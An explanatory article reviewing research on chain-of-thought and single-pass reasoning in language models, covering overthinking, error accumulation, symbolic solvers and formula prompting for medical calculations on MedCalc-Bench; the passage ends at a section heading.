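Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured the same limit with facts instead of sums. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, he asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age before it can identify the element. Without writing steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of these two-fact questions and 18% of three-fact questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-fact questions, every model was at or near chance.

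A comparison between two of his question sets shows how much one more dependent step costs.

| Question, answered with no written steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Recall two numbers, add them, and name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum. The two sets drew on slightly different facts, but this is unlikely to explain a 78-point fall. Recall is also part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the needed facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

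The models had some help in reaching the scores in the table. Opus 4.5 saw each question five times, and Gemini's prompt ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Gemini's three-fact score from 18% to 34%. It gives the model more positions to compute at before it must answer, but nobody has established that this is why it works. Baherwani and colleagues found gains of up to 13 points from filler, but in one of their multiplication tests the gain remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model was not using them to work on the problem in that test. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are also uncertain because users cannot switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong.

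In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of solving, without written steps, a competition math problem that would take a strong high-school student about 3.5 minutes. He estimated that this time doubles every nine months, which would put the best models at roughly nine minutes by the end of 2026 if the trend held. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the absolute times.

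A person can do a single sodium correction in well under 3.5 minutes. Current flagship models can probably solve many medical equations directly if they recall the formula. The models that Wang and colleagues tested are much weaker.

### What changes when the model writes "427"

When a model writes down a result, the result becomes part of the text, and the next pass processes it from the bottom layer up. The model can therefore use all of its layers again for the next operation. In the sodium problem, it no longer has to do the three dependent operations in a single pass.

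| Text so far ends with | Operation still to do | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 527 − 100 = | one subtraction | 427 |
| 0.024 × 427 = | one multiplication | 10.248 |
| 127 + 10.248 = | one addition | 137.248 |

The multiplication is the hardest of the three, and the model can split it further. It can write 427 × 20 = 8,540 and 427 × 4 = 1,708, add the results to get 10,248, and move the decimal point three places. The model can handle each of these steps well in a single pass.

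How much work a model leaves to each written step matters as much as whether it writes steps. When GPT-4 got the LDL cholesterol calculation wrong, it had written the expression correctly but still had to do a division and two subtractions before producing the next token, so its last line was in effect a direct answer to a smaller problem.

Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of written steps inside the network. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, describes a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse what higher layers computed at other positions. The mechanism substantially improved accuracy on questions that require chaining facts together. Writing a token has a similar effect without changing the model.

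The same survey reports a theoretical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot, in one pass, solve inherently serial problems whose required computation grows with the input. One example is deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, since the route can get longer as the network grows while the number of layers stays the same. Written steps remove this barrier because a longer problem can have a longer chain, but *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), another survey, adds that they do so only in part, since the benefit of a given chain is bounded as the number of required steps increases.

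*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines how accurate any transformer can be, however it was trained, when the content of its chain of thought is erased. Each task has a ceiling on this accuracy. If a chain lifts accuracy above the ceiling, no shallow computation could have written that chain. Its later parts must depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs need more of these successive steps. Once the chain is complete, a shallow computation can produce the answer from it, so all the serial computation is in the chain.

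The experiments asked models to combine a long list of moves, such as rotations of a shape, into the single move that has the same effect. Small transformers that wrote a chain of thought answered correctly at every input length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. The accuracy of models without a chain dropped to the predicted ceiling once the list became too long for their number of layers. Open reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their chains, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

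These theorems do not rule out a direct answer to the sodium problem, which always takes three operations. A long scoring rule does not need a long series of sequential steps either. The Caprini score has up to 31 inputs, but a model can in principle check the criteria in parallel and then add the points. For medical calculations, the practical limits are how accurately a model does each operation and how many it can do before it has to answer.

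### From worked examples to "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting became widely known through a paper that Jason Wei and colleagues at Google first posted in January 2022. They put eight worked examples with written reasoning before each question and compared this with the same examples showing only answers. Their best-known test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In the final version of the paper, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of the problems with answer-only examples and 56.9% with written reasoning. Smaller models gained little or got worse.

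Wei and colleagues also tried examples that gave the answer before the reasoning. These did no better than examples with no reasoning, as expected under the one-pass account, since reasoning written after the answer cannot affect it.

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not essential. They introduced zero-shot chain of thought, which adds "Let's think step by step" after the question and then uses a second prompt to extract the final answer from the model's response. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

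### Which tasks benefit

Both papers reported large gains, and people began adding step-by-step instructions to all kinds of tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether this was justified. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 research conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all the others. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because chain of thought uses more computation. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of computation to generate several direct answers and combine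 them, for example by majority vote.

Published papers may favour methods that worked, so the researchers also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. They made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language or reading comprehension. On 13 datasets of knowledge and everyday reasoning, only 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain. Of those 59 gains, 26 came from MMLU and its harder version MMLU Pro, exam-style tests that cover many subjects, including mathematics.

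Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

Medical calculations involve both kinds of task. The arithmetic is symbolic, but recalling a formula takes knowledge, and finding the right values in a patient's note is mostly reading. If the pattern holds, written steps should help with the arithmetic far more than with the other two. The 2024 results for GPT-4 fit this, since formula errors remained its most common failure even with chain of thought.

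### Planning, execution and symbolic solvers

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of a solution the written steps improve. They divided each problem into planning, which turns the question into a formal specification, and execution, which works out the answer from that specification. For the sodium problem, the plan would be `127 + 0.024 * (527 - 100)`, and execution would give 137.248. They compared five methods on mathematics and logic.

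| Method | Plan | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | not written | by the model, at once |
| Chain of thought | part of the written steps | by the model, step by step |
| Plan + direct answer | written as a program or logical formulas | by the model, at once |
| Plan + written steps | written as a program or logical formulas | by the model, step by step |
| Plan + solver | written as a program or logical formulas | by separate software |

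The solver was a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic. Both are symbolic solvers, programs that apply exact rules to formal expressions.

On many datasets, writing a plan and then answering at once did not produce most of the gain, so lacking a plan was not the models' main problem there. The models also needed to write out the execution, especially on problems with a lot of arithmetic. Yet in most settings, the solver beat both methods in which the model executed the steps itself, even though the researchers marked a mathematics problem wrong whenever the model's program would not run.

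The solver does better because it carries out each operation exactly, whatever the size of the numbers, while a model has some chance of error at every written step. If a model gets each operation right 98% of the time and never notices a mistake, it will get ten operations in a row right only 82% of the time. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. It is universal because a model can write steps about anything, including questions that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

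As the MedRaC tests showed, however, a solver cannot repair a plan that uses the wrong formula.

### How direct is a direct answer?

Newer and larger evaluations appear to contradict these gains. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, with and without "Let's think step by step" added to the question. On GSM8K, the phrase changed the scores of 17 models by about two points or less. GPT-4o went from 88.6% to 89.1%. The other three, all small models, gained 4 to 8 points.

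The bare question, however, included no instruction to leave out the working. Developers now train models on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and a model given a word problem will usually write out a solution without being asked. Khan and colleagues were therefore probably comparing one set of written steps with another.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how large this problem is. Only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined had constrained the direct answer. They also ran 29 open models on GSM8K, competition mathematics, and logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question with chain of thought and with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of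 the answer into the model's reply and stopped the reply after 16 more tokens.

When asked for the answer alone, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the GSM8K questions, ranging from 0% for some models to 100% for others. With no instruction about working, the average was 100%, which supports the suspicion about the bare prompts. Even with the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", the share was 33%.

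These long replies often contained reasoning. On the competition problems where a model's requested answer ran long, that answer was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same problems and 46.9% for chain of thought.

The effect was large for the strongest model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems, chain of thought gained 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. When an answer was requested, the model wrote long replies to 79% of the problems. If long replies score like chain of thought and short ones like forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be only 21% of the 16.0 points. That is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

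Baselines that only request a direct answer can also change which models seem to benefit from written steps. Forcing direct answers instead of requesting them reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. The choice of baseline also matters for Wei and colleagues' finding that large models gain more. On the competition problems, each extra point of direct accuracy went with about one extra point of gain when direct answers were forced, and with almost none when they were requested. Stronger models still gained more from written steps, but this didn't show when answers were only requested, because many of those models had already written steps in the baseline.

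Forcing also puts the model in an unusual position, and one model's replies in the study changed oddly when the researchers started them for it. But forcing matches the one-pass account more closely, because it limits how much the model can write before it gives an answer.

GPT-4's direct answers on MedCalc-Bench in 2024 were too short to contain any working, so its gain from chain of thought fairly measures what written steps added. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of their direct answers. Their Qwen3 models may have reasoned before replying, so the true gain from written steps could be much larger than the measured gain.

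## When do extra reasoning steps hurt?

Each written step lets a model do more computation but also adds a chance of error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never repairs an error, and needs every step for the answer, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps and 61% for 50.

This estimate is too pessimistic for a model that corrects some of its errors. If it corrected half of them, one step in 200 would leave an uncorrected error, and a 50-step solution would succeed 78% of the time. If it corrected 90% of them, the solution would succeed 95% of the time.

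It is less clear how much such repairs matter in practice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, at each step of a solution, how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. Turning on a model's thinking mode raised the share of solutions with a high chance of success at every step from 24% to 61%. Almost all of that increase came from a fall in solutions that never had a good chance, while the share that started badly and recovered grew little. The model may still routinely fix small slips, which this measure would mostly miss because a slip the model reliably corrects hardly changes its chance of success.

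Using pⁿ also assumes that every step is necessary. The sodium problem needs only three steps, but a model might also restate the question, explain why glucose dilutes sodium, and work out the result a second time. A mistake in this extra text matters only if the model carries it into the answer. Extra steps can also raise p. Splitting 427 × 0.024 into smaller products increases n, but the model is more likely to get each step right.

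*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts that made models reason at different lengths and found a sharp threshold for each question. A model solved the question only if its chain of thought exceeded a certain number of tokens. Tokens well beyond that threshold are surplus, and the rest of this section is mostly about whether they are merely wasteful or harmful.

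### The inverted U

If steps that are too large fail and too many steps accumulate errors, accuracy should rise and then fall as the number of steps grows. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When More is Less* by training small models to solve sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 in steps of a fixed size. This sum takes six steps with one addition per step, but only two with three additions per step: 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, then 10 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28. After each step, the model also rewrites the numbers it has yet to add.

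Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. For sums with 24 additions, it peaked at five steps. The last column of the table gives the success rate per step that would produce the measured accuracy if all steps were equally reliable.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 99.2% |
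| 12 | 2 | 89% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 98.4% |

A step with one addition was no more reliable than a step with five. The additions were already easy, so splitting them into more steps only gave the model more chances to miscopy the remaining numbers.

Wu and colleagues' theory has the same two sources of error. In each step the model can write down the wrong sub-problem, with probability σ, or give the wrong answer to the right one, with probability E. The accuracy of a solution with N steps is

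A(N) = α × [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ

where α is a constant. In the simplest version, E = T/(N × M), where T is the number of operations in the whole problem and M measures how many the model can handle at once. More steps make each sub-problem smaller and so reduce E, but σ depends only on the size of the whole problem, and the model runs that risk at every step. As an illustration, take T = 24, M = 24, σ = 2% and α = 1. Accuracy is zero with one step, 24% with two, 30% with five or six, and 22% with 24.

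The theory predicts that harder problems need longer solutions and that stronger models do best with shorter ones. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in their small models and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They gave the Qwen models 30 of the hardest MATH problems and collected 60 solutions of varied length to each. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion weights and four steps for the one with 72 billion. For the larger model, the longest solutions were up to 40 points less accurate than those of the best length. Luck probably inflated that gap somewhat, because the best length was chosen from many using only 30 problems.

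Among solutions to the same question, shorter ones also tend to be more accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several sampled chains was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate on mathematics than a random one. Across all the tests, the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that wrong responses were significantly longer than right ones.

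These comparisons do not show that length causes the errors. A model that starts with a wrong approach may write more as a result, and stopping it sooner would not have corrected the answer. A controlled test has to change the length and keep everything else the same, as Wu and colleagues did with their sums, or cut the same chain at different points.

### Error per step or limited attention?

Wu and colleagues' explanation depends on how hard each step is, and its simple form ignores where the step falls in the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that later steps are less reliable even when they are no harder. To take the next step, a model must find the current state of the problem in the text it has already written. They propose that the model's attention becomes more diffuse as this text grows, so it reads that state less accurately.

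The main test is a puzzle in which a model puts up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A search program solves it in under a tenth of a second. A single wrong swap spoils the solution, and the researchers know the smallest number of moves for each puzzle. GPT-4o succeeded 78% of the time on puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of the time on those that needed 30.

Guo and colleagues modelled the error at step d as

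ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d/L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier text well. Their values for GPT-4o come to an error of 2% plus 0.1 points for every step already taken. The table compares this with a constant error of 3%.

| Moves needed | GPT-4o's accuracy | Error that grows with each step | Constant error of 3% |
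|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| 50 | under 10% beyond this point | 10% | 22% |

The growing error fits these results better, which is expected because the researchers chose its values to match them. They also tested the curve on 5,000 individual puzzles and could reject a constant error.

They call the number of moves at which accuracy drops to 50% the deterministic horizon. It was between 19 and 31 for the 12 models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may go further. The number of moves a model can manage depends heavily on how reliable the answer has to be. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 22 moves at 50% accuracy and about two at 95%.

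To separate their explanation from that of Wu and colleagues, they tried several changes on puzzles that needed more than 20 moves.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 17% to 42%, depending on the model |
| Prompt that encourages longer reasoning | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
| Prompt that gives the smallest number of moves | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
| Extra training on 5,000 shortest solutions (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 0.9 points higher |
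| Search program that the model can call | 76% to 94% |

Guo and colleagues reason that if badly chosen step sizes were the problem, training on solutions of the ideal length should have helped by at least 5 points. But Wu and colleagues never predicted a gain of that size, and the training test used only one small model. Guo and colleagues' direct evidence about attention is also thin. Accuracy fell as attention became more diffuse in all five open models they examined, but both change with the length of the solution, so either could be a by-product of the other. They estimate that the measured growth in diffuseness accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error.

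The two explanations are also hard to tell apart with these data. Puzzles that need 30 moves are harder as well as longer, and in Wu and colleagues' formula the risk of writing down the wrong sub-problem already rises with the size of the whole problem. Guo and colleagues accept that both mechanisms probably contribute.

Their experiment shows that long chains of exact, necessary steps often fail, and that a program does much better. It provides little evidence about surplus steps. They exclude short word problems such as those in GSM8K from their claim, because these need few steps and written reasoning still helps with them. The sodium problem needs far fewer steps than the horizon. Adding up a Caprini score one criterion at a time could take 31 steps, but the model then has to keep track of only one small number, which is much easier than tracking the order of 16 items.

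### Answers that turn from right to wrong

A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it replies, often reaches the right answer well before it stops. To find where this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each model's full reasoning at every line break and forced an answer from each partial text by adding a sentence saying that the solution was clear. The earliest cut that gives the right answer marks the point where the model could have stopped. The paper calls the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

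They did this mainly with models that read images, and also with two language models on text. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Model and test | No written reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the earliest right answer | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
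| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Full reasoning beat no reasoning in every row. Stopping at the earliest right answer would have helped much more, but this isn't possible in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

It also gives lucky guesses full credit. Qwen3's reasoning on an AIME problem averaged about 370 pieces, and the model was forced to answer at each cut. Even with a small chance of being right each time, it would probably be right at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, whereas their image models lost right answers more often on questions with no options (24% of solved problems, against 11%). This is a fair point, but it does not show how much of the 33.3% is due to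 lucky guesses.

In the image tests, another language model sorted by cause 4,842 cases where extra reasoning hurt. Most came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any test and often made up less than 10%. In one case, a model gave the correct angle of 65°, kept reasoning, wrote that 2x = 23°, and concluded that x = 61°.

Stopping the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five pieces in a row shortened the text by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The researchers also report that the share of harmful cases rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Together, the figures imply that the shortened texts contained a right answer for 82.7% of the problems and the full texts for only 76.6%, which is impossible unless the model wrote the shortened texts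 separately. The drop in accuracy is the safer result.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by sampling more answers. They tested six open reasoning models on 963 questions, with 16 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. The share of right answers at cut k is P(k), and L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens up to that point. The reference point k* is the earliest cut with the highest P(k), and n is the end of the chain. The two measures are:

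Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

The ratio is the share of the reasoning that comes after the point where accuracy is highest, and the degradation is the accuracy lost between that point and the end. If a chain has 4,000 tokens, and accuracy peaks at 14 of 16 correct answers after 1,000 tokens and falls to 12 of 16 by the end, the ratio is 75% and the degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

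| Test | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, full reasoning | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |

On MATH, nearly four-fifths of the reasoning was surplus, but it lowered accuracy by less than two points. On GPQA, a smaller share was surplus, but the loss was nine times as large. The amount of surplus text therefore poorly predicts the loss in accuracy. If a model gets a question wrong at every cut, the whole chain also counts as surplus, because the model reaches its highest accuracy, zero, before it writes anything.

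The degradation figures are somewhat too high because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. For example, a model might answer a GPQA question correctly half the time at every cut, so that further reasoning has no effect. A sample of 16 answers would typically miss the true rate by about 12 points in either direction. A chain of 5,700 tokens has about 22 cuts, and the best of 22 such samples would usually be more than 20 points above the true rate, so the measure would show a large loss where none occurred. This happens much less on MATH, where models get most questions right at almost every cut, which probably explains part of the difference between the two tests.

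Guan and colleagues tested how the number of samples affects the measured loss. With 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers per cut, the average loss over all four tests was 11.07, 9.87, 9.34 and 9.03 points. These figures lie almost exactly on the curve a + b/√m, where m is the number of answers per cut and a is about 7. If that curve holds for larger m, about 7 of the 9 points would remain with unlimited sampling, so limited sampling doesn't explain most of the loss.

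Recovering those points would require knowing where to stop each chain. Stopping every chain at its best point would raise accuracy from 72% to about 81%, while using the best token limit for each question would raise it to about 76%.

The better-sampled study also found far less harm on mathematics. Guan and colleagues' two Qwen3 models lost 1.5 and 2.5 points on AIME, while Caldarella and colleagues counted 33.3% of problems as harmed in their study. The models and problem sets were not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies count right answers. Caldarella and colleagues count any correct answer along the way, while Guan and colleagues average 16 answers.

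### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

The losses so far come from reasoning that goes on too long, but on some tasks any written reasoning makes a model do worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks among psychology experiments in which people sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. They adapted six of these experiments and ran them on models with and without chain of thought. The scores for GPT-4o illustrate the results.

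| Task | Without steps | With steps | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six of seven also did worse |
| Pick out the same face among five images | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five also did worse |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, where a simple rule has exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds | Both others also took longer |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements | 53.2% | 93.9% | Two did better, two did worse |
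| Judge the water level in a tilted cup | 38% | 40% | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many features | 80% | 87% | Two did better, one did worse |

The largest drop was in the letter-string task. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Random guessing would score 50%. This 36.3-point gap compares two models, because users could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is therefore a better measure of the harm from written steps.

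In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each licence plate uniquely identified a vehicle. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it kept relying on the general feature and stayed at about 80% accuracy, even though the correct labels were in the conversation. When the prompt explicitly told it to match licence plates, written reasoning no longer made it less accurate.

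Liu and colleagues chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, and they expected reasoning steps to hurt models too on the first three. The results therefore don't show how often steps hurt across tasks. None of the six is a calculation with a known formula. Steps did the most damage where the answer depended on a pattern that is hard to put into words, such as the look of a face. The apartment task is the closest to a calculation, because the models added up how much each feature mattered. Three of the four models scored higher with steps on this task when one apartment was clearly the best. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, often failed to return any answer after its reasoning.

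A problem similar to the one in the vehicle task might occur with medical scoring rules, where a model could apply a familiar general rule and overlook an exception stated in the prompt. These experiments did not test this on medical scores.

### When more steps hurt a calculation

For a trivial sum, extra steps mainly add tokens. On MATH, Guan and colleagues' models wrote about 3,700 tokens per problem, although they could answer 69% of the problems with no reasoning. GPT-4's written solutions on MedCalc-Bench averaged about 200 tokens. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports two findings that help explain the excess. When a model reviews its own reasoning, it mostly confirms what it already has, and the length of a chain often depends on how familiar the problem is from training rather than on how much computation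 it needs. A model could therefore write at length about an easy sum in an unusual format. The added risk of error is small but not zero, judging by the 1.83 points on MATH.

Extra reasoning steps don't help when a model is missing a formula, because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never stored. A model can work out some things from general knowledge, such as how to convert between two units, but it cannot deduce the factor of 0.024 in the Hillier equation, which came from measurements on six volunteers. Without that factor, the model will carry out the remaining steps correctly on the wrong number. Similarly, models did about equally well on the cup task with and without steps, since they lacked the physical experience that helps people.

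Long exact arithmetic hurts because every step is necessary and any of them can fail. Most medical formulas look short, but some need a lot of arithmetic. Raising a laboratory value to the power −1.154 by hand takes a logarithm, a multiplication and an exponential, each with many digits. A tolerance of 5% allows for rounding but not for a misplaced digit early on. A short program avoids the problem if the model uses it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking switched on tried to do a computation entirely in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, while the same model without thinking called the code tool and got it right.

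Finally, a model can reopen a correct early answer. In the sodium problem, it might reach 137.248 in three lines and then recall that a factor of 4.0 units per 100 mg/dL fits better when glucose is above 400. This patient's glucose is 527, so the objection sounds reasonable, and the model would revise its answer to 144.08. But the question asked for the Hillier equation, so the revision is wrong. Final-answer grading on MedCalc-Bench would still accept it, because it falls 0.03 inside the accepted range, while step-wise grading would reject the formula. Neither Caldarella and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested medical calculations. Their results suggest that a model is more likely to lose a right answer when choosing the formula or reading the note, where it is less certain and has more than one plausible option, than when doing the arithmetic.

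## What does one worked example add?

A model that never learned the Hillier factor cannot work it out by reasoning, so the prompt has to supply it. A worked example can do this, and adding one raised the score of every model that Wang and colleagues compared. A worked example contains more than a formula, though, and their comparison does not show which part of it helped.

### Format, method and facts

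The worked example for the sodium problem included the line "130 + 0.024 × (300 − 100) = 130 + 4.8 = 134.8". This shows the format of a good answer, a single number at the end, and a method, which is to write out the formula, put in the patient's values and do one operation at a time. It also contains two facts about the Hillier equation, the factor of 0.024 and the subtraction of 100 from the glucose value.

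Models do get these facts wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432 for the same patient, using the older factor of 1.6 per 100 mg/dL and leaving out the subtraction. The two mistakes partly cancel. Correcting only the factor would give 139.648, and correcting only the subtraction would give 133.832. All three wrong results are within 5% of the right answer, 137.248, so final-answer grading accepts them.

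The example has to include the written working. If it gave only the inputs and the result (sodium 130, glucose 300, corrected sodium 134.8), the model's wrong formula would fit it too, because 0.016 × 300 and 0.024 × 200 are both 4.8.

### The formula without a worked example

If the facts matter most, a prompt that states the formula but contains no solved problem should also produce a large gain. Krohn-Grimberghe tested this with "open-book prompting", which puts the calculator's specification in the prompt. Each specification, taken from MedCalc-Bench's own code, gives the formula or scoring table, a definition of each input with its unit, and any notes on which version to use.

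The test used two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-4.6V attempted all 1,100 problems in the "Verified" test set, and GLM-4.7 attempted a sample of 275 that covered all 55 calculators.

| Prompt | GLM-4.6V (1,100 problems) | GLM-4.7 (275 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no formula | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| Specification added | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| Specification and guidance on the steps | 82.0% | 84.0% |

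The specification raised the scores by 30 and 50 points. The guidance then told the models to list the hospital visits in the note, choose the first emergency or inpatient admission, take values only from that visit, convert the units and compute the result. With this guidance, GLM-4.6V solved six more problems and GLM-4.7 solved four fewer.

The guidance did help with one note, in which a man's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. Without the guidance, GLM-4.7 used the earlier value, which doubles the estimate of his kidney function from about 30 to 61 mL per minute. With it, the model correctly used the later value. Either few problems depended on such choices or the extra rules caused about as many errors as they prevented.

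The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the formula because both models could run Python, even though the prompts did not ask them to. Krohn-Grimberghe ran the two models through different software and suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did its arithmetic in Python even with the original prompt. That would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points with that prompt. GLM-4.7's 36.0% is close to 34.8%, the best score for direct prompting on a Stanford leaderboard that uses the same test set. A model that has the formula can also put it into a program, so some of the gain may come from combining the formula with Python.

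The open-book prompt also included an instruction to list every input with its unit before answering, which the original prompt lacked. The specification gave the version of each formula that the answer key used, so part of the gain may come from problems where the model already knew a different valid version.

A test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion without Python. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the formula that MedRaC had looked up, but no solved problem. Their judge recorded 1,308 errors in its solutions, compared with 1,468 with one worked example and 2,460 with plain chain of thought. For this model, the formula alone removed at least as many errors as a full example.

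Scoring rules are a partial exception, as the MedRaC results showed. For them, the method in the example seems to matter as well as the facts. For instance, a rule may give a point for "recent immobilisation" without making clear whether three days in bed counts.

### How high could scores go?

Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated how many of the problems a strong model could solve with the specification. Given the specification and guidance, GLM-4.6V had solved 902 of the 1,100 problems and missed 198. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempted those 198 at its highest reasoning setting, with search and other tools, and solved 140. Adding these to the 902 gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%.

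An audit of the remaining 58 problems attributed 29 to likely model errors and 19 to faulty reference answers or marking. The other 10 were too ambiguous to decide. Counting the last two groups as solved raises the estimate to 97.4%.

GPT-5.2 never attempted the 902 problems that the weaker model had solved, and the estimate assumes it would get all of them right. If it missed 2% of them, the lower figure would fall to about 93%. The audit also drew on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers. The ceiling is therefore approximate, and it applies to a strong model with tools, not to the formula alone. Even so, most problems that look hard without the formula can be solved once it is in the prompt.

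### Examples of a method the model already knows

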